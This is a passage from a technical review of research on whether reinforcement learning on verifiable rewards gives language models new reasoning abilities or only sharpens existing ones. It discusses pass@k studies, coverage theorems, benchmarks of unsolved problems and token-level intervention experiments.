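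However, this limit is informative only when δ is very small. Since e^b is at least 1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever δ is 0.5 or more, and no probability can exceed 1. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 15.6% to 77.9%, R1-Zero's average scores before and after training. That change requires a divergence of at least 0.96. The theorem therefore sets no effective limit in the cases where reinforcement learning has made a large difference.

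A later version of the paper draws a more favourable conclusion from the formula for the ideal policy. Because that policy favours all correct outputs equally, pass@k can't fall for any k, and a solution below the cutoff can rise above it. The first version also had a theorem that training on reward always lowers entropy. The later one gives a counterexample, in which a model goes from being right 10% of the time to 50% and its outputs become more varied.

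If a solution is very rare rather than impossible, the argument also stops carrying over from one round to the next. Multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero, but a probability of one in 100,000 can rise a little in each round until ordinary sampling finds the solution. It is also hard to measure by sampling how rare a solution is. The later version calculates that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

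### Two steps at 5% each

A more basic problem with the first premise is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes the probabilities of outputs for other prompts, including outputs nobody has sampled.

Suppose a problem takes two steps, and a model gets each step right 5% of the time, independently of the other. It solves the problem in 0.25% of attempts. A GRPO group of eight rollouts will contain a success only about 2% of the time, so training on this problem alone would be very slow. But suppose the training set also contains problems that need only one of the steps. About 34% of groups on those problems will contain a success. If training on them raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the two-step problem 81% of the time, even if it never received a reward for solving it.

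With two steps, this isn't yet capability extension, because the base model would have an 81% chance of at least one success in about 660 attempts. With ten steps, the base model would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts and the trained model about once in three. The ten-step case easily meets the definition of capability extension, although training had the same effect in both cases, making each step more reliable. The disagreement about whether reinforcement learning "sharpens" or "creates" capabilities is partly about whether to describe the steps or the whole solution.

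Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, build their account of reinforcement learning on this arithmetic. They assume that a problem breaks down into a fixed chain of steps and that success on each step is independent, so that

$$P(\text{solution})\approx\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(\text{step}_j)$$

With five steps at 30% each, the product is 0.24%. At 70% each, it is 17%.

To test this, they generated problems in four invented algebraic systems, which are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one of them, the model adds three-letter codes position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so ACZ and BBC combine to give BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training,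 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards. On those problems, the average success rate was about 60%. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

This is good evidence against the first premise, because no training rollout solved a multi-step problem. It is weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability. Failing 128 times doesn't rule out that the model could already solve the problem, since a model with a true success rate of 0.24% would have about a 92% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. The scoring also required an exactly matching answer in a box, so some of the improvement could have come from learning the format. A high correlation shows that the two quantities rise together, but they could do so without being equal.

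Despite the gains, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had already mastered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards the average over all problems and so allows performance to fall on a few. Training that changes shared weights to add some abilities can therefore remove others.

The independence assumption fails badly in an experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026). Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. The first operation moves the first digit to the end, and the second adds three to the first digit, so applying them in turn changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. After supervised training on the operations separately, each model performed both almost perfectly. By the product rule, they should also have been almost perfect on chains of two to four operations, but none solved any of 150 such problems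 in 64 attempts each.

Reinforcement learning on chains then did not improve two of the three models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, raised its single-attempt success rate from zero to 48%. Qu later found that, before training, it had solved six of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. For one of the models that hadn't improved, 100 worked examples of chains raised the success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

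Combining steps can therefore be a separate skill, which a model may lack even when it can do each step. The supervised training might also have taught these models to stop after one operation, which would make their failure less surprising. Either way, reinforcement learning needed at least a few complete solutions to start from. The two-step example works only if a model that can do each step will also try them in sequence.

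### Does processing data add information?

A more general objection comes from information theory. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. If X is the facts about the world, Y is the base model, and Z is a new model trained only on the base model's output, then the new model can't contain more information about the world than the base model does.

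This objection is valid when the model receives no feedback from outside. It doesn't apply to training with a verifier, because the verifier's answer key also depends on the facts. But a right-or-wrong check supplies at most one bit per rollout, so such checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte, in all of R1-Zero's training. That is too little to teach many new facts, but it could be enough to select among ways of working that the model already had.

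Most rollouts supply less than one bit, because an expected result carries little information. The average is 0.29 bits per rollout at a 5% success rate, and 0.025 bits at 0.25%, the rate for the two-step problem.

Even without a verifier, the inequality doesn't rule out useful improvement, because this measure of information ignores how much computation it takes to derive a result. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so writing them down adds no information, but it saves the reader from searching for them. Likewise, the axioms of a mathematical theory determine all of its theorems, but proving them still takes work. A model could search at length for the consequences of what it already represents, train on the results, and then produce them quickly.

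In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) reply to the data-processing objection by describing self-improvement as a computational gain, in which training makes "hidden knowledge" in the model easier to reach.

### The gap between checking and generating

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. When checking is easier than generating, rejection fine-tuning can make a model's typical output as good as its best output used to be. The gain lasts only as long as the check can separate better samples from worse ones.

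The check can come from outside, as with an answer key or a proof checker, or from the model itself. Huang and colleagues study the second case, citing several earlier findings that language models are often better at judging responses than at writing good ones. They analyse a very simple form of self-judgement, in which the model scores a response by the probability it gives to the whole text. Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the response with the highest score is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

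For example, suppose a model begins its response with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. After X, three continuations are equally likely, and after Y the model always continues the same way. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each point, starts with X and produces a response with probability 0.2, even though the most likely complete response starts with Y and has probability 0.4.

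### When imitating one's best output is enough

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any training that moves a model towards the responses it scores highest itself. Their theorems concern how many samples this takes. The crucial quantity is how often the base model π₀ already writes its own likeliest response y*, which they measure by a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

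If the most likely response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the base model and reading its probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to C.

The second theorem shows that simple imitation comes close to this limit. The developer draws N responses for each prompt, keeps the likeliest one, and fine-tunes the model on the responses kept. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is

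$$m\approx\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. The resulting model gives the likeliest response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With C at 100 and ε at 0.1, N would be on the order of 1,000. There is little need to make δ very small, because greedy decoding is certain to find a response once its probability exceeds one half. The theorem does assume that the network can represent the distribution of these best-of-N responses and that training finds the best fit.

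Reinforcement learning on the same score can work with only two samples per prompt, but it needs more prompts, and the most likely response must be more likely than the runner-up by some fixed margin. Otherwise their rewards are almost equal, and training has to be extremely precise to prefer the right one. Imitation doesn't have this difficulty, because it keeps the more likely response however small the difference.

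Reinforcement learning can gain an advantage by exploring. The lower limit applies to methods that sample only from the fixed base model. An online method can sample from the model as it changes and add a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then depends on how much some responses reveal about others, rather than on C. This number is much smaller in favourable cases, but there is no reduction in the worst case. GRPO samples from the changing model, but its standard form has no such bonus, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

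These theorems don't guarantee that sharpened responses are correct, so sharpening helps only if more likely responses tend to be correct. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer A had a probability of 0.7 and the correct answers B and C had 0.2 and 0.1, perfect sharpening would make the model write A every time. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one, which was often more accurate than greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved accuracy in the smaller set of cases they tried. But a model that scores responses only by its own likelihood can't get beyond its most likely answer, whereas an external verifier could reward B and C from the start.

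### What pretraining has to supply

The theorems on imitation take the base model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how next-token prediction produces it. They compare the model with the distribution p of its training data:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\ge N\right]$$

Cov_N is the probability that a response drawn from the data is one the model produces at most 1/N as often as the data does, so a low value is good. Suppose 10% of the solutions in the data use an unusual method, but only 0.1% of the model's responses do, with every such solution underrepresented by the same factor of 100. Cov₅₀ is then 0.1 because the factor is above 50, and Cov₂₀₀ is zero because it is below 200. In 200 attempts, the model is more likely to use the method at least once than a single draw from the data is to contain it.

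Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. The difference matters because best-of-N does not change the model's weights, while GRPO updates them and can improve performance on problems the model never solved in training.

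Cross-entropy gives a limit on coverage, but the limit becomes useless for long responses. Cov_N is at most the KL divergence from the data to the model divided by log(N/e), and that divergence adds up over tokens. With a divergence of 5 and a tolerated error of 0.1, guaranteeing coverage this way would take around e⁵⁰ attempts, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros.

The divergence is an average, so a few responses that the model badly underrates can dominate it, whereas coverage counts each of them only once, however badly it is underrated. For example, suppose a model learns to answer yes or no from 500 examples, and the true share of "yes" is 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that no "yes" appears in the examples. If none does, the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the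 divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage stayed about the same.

Their main theorem generalises this. When next-token prediction finds the best fit to its data, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy as the data grow, with no penalty for longer responses. It improves faster still for large N. This helps explain why a base model whose first attempt is mediocre can be a good starting point for training on reward. The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly. Also, good coverage of the data helps with a task only if the data contain successful solutions to it.

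Lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee better coverage, either. In the graph experiment, the divergence kept falling throughout training, but coverage eventually began to get worse. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a worse model for best-of-N sampling than comparing checkpoints by how badly each underestimated the probability of the responses in the data.

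## Observation: trained models against their base models over many attempts

Theory leaves open whether a trained model can do more in practice than its base model, so researchers have compared released models. They draw hundreds of answers to each problem from both models and measure how pass@k changes with the number of attempts, k. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should match the trained model's pass@k given enough attempts.

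The best-known comparison, by Yue and colleagues, was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. They found that over many attempts, base models usually catch up with their trained versions and often overtake them.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 99%. Suppose training then produces a model that solves 60 of these problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. The trained model's pass@1 is 54%, but its pass@256 is only 60%, and the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts.

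Almost any user would prefer the trained model, but it has still lost some ability, and we can't measure how much from a curve that stops at 256 attempts. If the trained model solved each of the other 40 problems once in 10,000 attempts on average instead of never, its pass@256 would rise only to 61%, but it would solve nearly all of them with 50,000 attempts.

Pass@k also gives only a net result. A trained model that gained 10 problems and lost 15 would have a lower curve than its base model. We have to look at individual problems to find the 10 gains.

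### What Yue and colleagues compared

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They compared each base model with a version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME scores. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to AIME 2024.

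For programming and for problems with images, the starting models had already received some post-training, because reinforcement learning tends to be unstable on these tasks when it starts from a pure base model. These comparisons therefore isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but their starting models aren't strictly base models.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. On mathematics problems, they could write up to 16,384 tokens. The largest k was 128 on most of the bigger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and another small competition set.

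The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems and free-form answers, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models on a single attempt at AIME 2024, but their base models also overtook them with more attempts. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is very unlikely to explain them because a program has to pass a full set of tests.

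The lists of solved problems include few that only the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In the part of a programming benchmark for which Yue and colleagues list results, the base model also solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other. That one problem may be a counterexample to the claim that training adds nothing, but a single success could also be chance.

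### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning paths. They support this with perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A low perplexity means a model gives the tokens of a text a high probability on average. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the 7B base model and 16 from its trained version, then measured the base model's perplexity on both sets. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

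This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the tokens that matter. If a 1,000-token solution included a step that the base model takes only once in 10,000 attempts, that step would raise the perplexity by less than 1% compared with a step that was certain. If reinforcement learning mostly changes a small share of tokens, as the token-replacement experiment mentioned earlier suggests, perplexity is a poor way to detect the change.

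### Algorithms and training time

To test whether the gap also depends on the training algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, on 2,000 competition problems. They then tested the resulting models on 821 held-out problems from the same source. The algorithms produced similar results. Single-attempt scores ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, up from 10.2% for the base model. At 256 attempts, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and the base model scored 69.1%.

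So three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, all six beat it, though by no more than 1.2 points. These results are closer to a tie than to the paper's general statement that base models score higher when k is large. A clear deficit appears only when GRPO training continues:

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out: pass@1 | Held-out: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@256 |
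|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on held-out problems. With 128 prompts per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 training problems. At least part of the lost coverage may therefore come from training too long on too little data.

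Yue and colleagues also define a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. On the held-out problems, the gap was between 41 and 45 points for every algorithm. They reasonably read this as room for improvement, but they assume the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling when they define the gap, so the gap can't be evidence that it is one.

Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k, although this run was shorter. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. In the ideal case, a KL penalty preserves the variety of correct answers, so this drop is another sign that real training doesn't reach the ideal.

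### Sampling settings

The sampling settings can exaggerate the trained model's losses. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability.

Suppose a solution depends on choosing the less likely of two tokens, and training moves the odds from 80:20 to 90:10. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds become about 91:9 for the base model and 97.5:2.5 for the trained model. Top-p sampling then keeps both tokens for the base model but discards the rarer one for the trained model. The trained model would never produce the solution, however many attempts it had, even though training only halved its underlying probability of choosing that token.

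Yue and colleagues tested part of this by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, which took a temperature of about 0.9 on one benchmark. In the two-token example, this would bring the discarded token back. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the sampling settings probably account for only some of the loss. The base model gets worse above a temperature of 1.0, where its text becomes less coherent.

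### Learning from a stronger teacher

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Oat-Zero, its reward-trained version, and with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by the much larger R1. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every k. They conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns that the base model lacked, whereas reinforcement learning uses patterns the base model already has.

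They explain the difference by comparing language models with programs that learned to play Go. Those programs started from scratch and found strategies no human had taught them. The space of possible texts is far larger than that of Go games, so a language model needs pretraining to earn any reward. But pretraining also limits the search, because most outputs that differ greatly from what the base model would write are nonsense and earn no reward.

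The contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning is less sharp than it looks, because R1 itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The patterns that distillation passed on to the small model may therefore partly come from that training. The experiment shows that a 7B model can learn to solve more problems than its base model does, but not where the teacher's ability came from.

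### Counting only sound reasoning

Yue and colleagues read some of the rarest correct solutions to see whether lucky guesses explain the base models' lead at large k. On AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning. Of the remaining 18, the 7B base model solved seven in fewer than 5% of attempts. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had six such problems, and four had at least one sound solution. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one.

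By this check, the base model's correct answers were no more often due to luck than the trained model's, but the numbers are small, and the flawed Aimeville solution suggests that the standard was lenient.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply a stricter standard on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They use an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge each chain of thought three times, and report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable.

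They applied this to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

One of their examples shows why the two measures give different results. In an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model's solution assumes the rhombus is a square, then puts the intersection of the diagonals in the wrong place, and still reaches the correct answer, 480.

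A judge's mistakes alone could create this kind of gap. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions. A base model with one sound solution among 1,024 attempts would lose credit for the problem 30% of the time, while a trained model with 50 sound solutions would almost never lose it. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read cases where a model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning, and they report that they agreed with the rejections. That makes the AIME result fairly convincing, although the judge's instructions list missing steps as a fault, which could count against a model that writes briefly.

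The trained model's advantage doesn't extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A second pair of 7B models, whose starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, showed no clear gap in mathematics at large k, even under the stricter measure.

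They found a clearer result in programming, using ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled model, stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead of its starting model on the version they tested, though the gap came only from the medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with two other programming models. The outcome evidently depends on the training recipe and the difficulty of the test, so neither result can be generalized to all reinforcement learning.

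### How a reward for answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding only the answer also improves the reasoning. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning is right 90% of the time, unsound reasoning is right 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in a fifth of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. In a large GRPO group, a sound attempt has an average advantage of about +1.46 and an unsound one about −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though it sometimes rewards unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

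Once every sampled answer to a problem is correct, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, so training no longer favors sound reasoning over flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, and after 400 steps the model answered many of the training problems correctly almost every time. On a typical one of these problems, the judge still found flawed reasoning in about 30% of the correct answers.

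### Longer training, and problems that base models fail

*ProRL* (2025) raises a different objection, that earlier experiments kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. It describes training a distilled 1.5B model for longer and on more varied tasks, and concludes that this expands what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* reports new reasoning patterns but also acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

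A more direct test uses only problems that the starting model fails. Standard benchmarks contain few such problems, since base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 when given 1,024 attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces a benchmark built for this test.

They began with 53,682 competition problems from two public training sets and kept those that had whole-number answers and weren't multiple choice. They removed every problem that a distilled 7B model could solve in 16 attempts and randomly sampled the rest. To check the answer keys, they kept a problem only if one of two much stronger OpenAI models reached the listed answer within two attempts. This left 184 problems. Each of 21 open models with at most 8 billion parameters attempted every problem 1,024 times. For 181 of the problems, at least one model failed every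 attempt. For 41, all 11 of the models they classed as base models failed every attempt.

These 41 problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 estimated their difficulty for humans on a ten-point scale, with a median of 4 and none above 6.5.

For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted how many of its starting model's failures it solved in 1,024 attempts:

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after training |
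|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, first release | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second release | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
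| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

With longer training, ProRL's second release solved only two more problems than its first. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its higher sampling temperature and its controls on entropy during training let it explore more. It also started from a larger model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

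Even the small gains may be partly luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row. Without any further training, it would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. The published comparison has no second run of the starting models, so we don't know how many of the 115 or 99 problems they would have solved in one. The benchmark also checks only the final answer, so a guess can count as a success.

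This test is also too weak to establish capability extension, because each trained model had as many attempts as its starting model. It would be strong evidence of a new ability if Skywork-OR1 solved its 21 problems within ten attempts each, but if it needed most of the 1,024 attempts, its success rate might have risen only from one in 3,000 to one in 1,000.

The distilled Qwen3 models show that models of this size can learn to solve most of these problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning falls short because its exploration doesn't find the right reasoning, not because the models can't learn it. This seems plausible, though the comparison favours distillation. The Qwen3 models started from base models, while the reward-trained models started from models that had already learned from R1 and so had fewer easy gains left.

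### A few worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add a little help from a teacher model on problems with no correct rollouts, which give GRPO no signal. They first sample each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model solves rarely or not at all. They then fine-tune the model on teacher-written solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems per round, and run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level. They repeat the cycle three times.

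Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% before training, 26.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 52.2% after training with the curriculum.

The method combines reinforcement learning with distillation, so its gains don't show that reward alone can extend a model's abilities. Cai and colleagues compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, which leaves the contribution of each part unclear. By their calculation, a problem could still have a success rate of up to 1.2% after 256 failed attempts, so many of the "unsolved" problems may have been solvable with more attempts.

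There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues use to judge AIME solutions, scores 0% on a single attempt at AIME 2024 in Cai and colleagues' tests. A limit on response length that cuts off its long reasoning would explain this, but Cai and colleagues don't state one. With such a limit, part of the gain could come from learning to finish in time. The figures are also inconsistent, since the pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems but a separate count gives 86. The 9.8-point gain is best treated as promising but preliminary until someone repeats the experiment with clearly stated settings.

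### Unknown pretraining data and small models

Most of these studies rely on Qwen models, whose pretraining data are private. If a base model saw a benchmark problem and its solution during pretraining, it may reproduce that solution once in several hundred attempts, so its pass@k at large k would partly measure memorization. Wen and colleagues found their largest gap between trained and base models on AIME 2025, which was released after Qwen2.5-32B's training data had been collected, and they suggest that the absence of leaked problems may explain it. Private pretraining data also make it hard to tell whether any skill a trained model shows is new.

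The models are also small by the standards of leading developers. MATH-Beyond tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments by Yue and colleagues use models of up to 32 billion. In their NeurIPS talk, they reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which Mistral had trained by reinforcement learning alone. That model was close to the frontier in mid-2025. The result was the same, but they limited their conclusion to reinforcement learning as the open-source community currently practises it.

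## Intervention experiments: where the gain from reinforcement learning lies

Pass@k curves compare what two models can solve, but they don't show which changes in behaviour raise the trained model's scores. To find out, researchers give a base model one feature of the trained model, such as the opening word of its responses, or they replace the reward with noise. They then measure how much of the gain appears.

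### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and two universities trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics. They tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 responses to each. Training raised the average single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also changed the style of the responses. After training, they usually began "Alright, I have this problem", were twice as long, and contained "Wait" about 5.7 times each, up from 0.3.

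To locate the gain, the researchers ran the base and trained models on the same growing text and compared their most likely next tokens at each position. They added the trained model's token when the two differed and sampled from the base model otherwise. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 per response, and the score rose to 18.4%. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

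The high recovery is partly built into the procedure, which follows the trained model wherever the two models disagree. If the researchers had always taken the most likely token instead of sampling, the output would have matched the trained model's exactly. The more informative result is that the two models had the same first choice at 96% of positions and differed at the other 4%.

The researchers then split the gain into parts:

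| Text generation | Average single-attempt score (%) | Solved in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

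Forcing the base model to start its response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is rough, since forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Part of the effect may also come from the prompt format. In 43% of responses, the base model's most likely first token was "Assistant", which continues the chat format instead of starting a solution. The paper also cites Sophie Wang and colleagues (2026), who describe such openings as cues from the training data.

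The later choices matter more. With the same opening, using the trained model's tokens at the later positions added another 5.2 points, while using the base model's top tokens there added only 1.5. The benefit therefore comes mainly from which tokens the trained model prefers, and less from reduced randomness in sampling.

Most of the borrowed tokens look trivial. The researchers examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and about three quarters of the replacements swapped one ordinary word for another. But one token can redirect a solution. A 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed all 16 attempts, twice answering 118, the sum of the two counts. In a response with borrowed tokens, the base model wrote 118 and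 was about to start a new section, but the trained model's token "Wait" was used instead. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, found that both families contain (0, 0), and answered 117.

Inserting "Wait" by rule doesn't reproduce this. When the researchers inserted it wherever the base model began a new section after a formula, the score fell by more than half. A well-placed "Wait" doesn't guarantee a correct solution either. On the AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a borrowed "Wait" led the model to output a question about whether the diagonals must lie on the axes, but the rest of the solution still assumed they did, and the answer was wrong.

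A classifier that used mainly the base model's confidence was very good at identifying the positions where training had changed the probabilities most. But resampling from the base model at those positions brought no improvement, so the base model's confidence indicates where a decision matters but not which token to choose.

### Why a sparse change can still be a large one

If a solution depends on ten such decisions, making each one more reliable can extend the model's capabilities, even if those ten tokens are in a response of several thousand, as in the earlier arithmetic of ten-step problems. The share of tokens that training changes is therefore weak evidence about whether the trained model can solve anything new.

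The evidence of new abilities in this model is weak. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Generation with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

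Combining the two models' strengths requires mixing them within a response. A mixture of whole responses, with 92% of attempts from the trained model and the rest from the base model, solved only 61.5% of problems. The better result from mixing within responses suggests that it is possible to keep much of the accuracy gain without the full loss of variety that came with it. The comparison is based on attempts rather than computation, though, and borrowing tokens means running both models at every step.

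### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, a sampling method that sharpens it directly should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete response y with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^\alpha$$

where π₀ is the base model. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no verifier, so it favours the responses the base model considers likely, whether or not they are correct.

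Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, three responses beginning with X each have a probability of 0.2, and one beginning with Y has a probability of 0.4. With α = 4, power sampling chooses Y about 84% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 chooses X about 84% of the time, because it chooses the first token using only the total probabilities, which are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y.

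Computing the exact power distribution would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The sampler writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities under the base model, with a correction for how likely the sampler was to propose each one. In their experiments, the sampler attempted ten such rewrites per block, which used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation on MATH-500.

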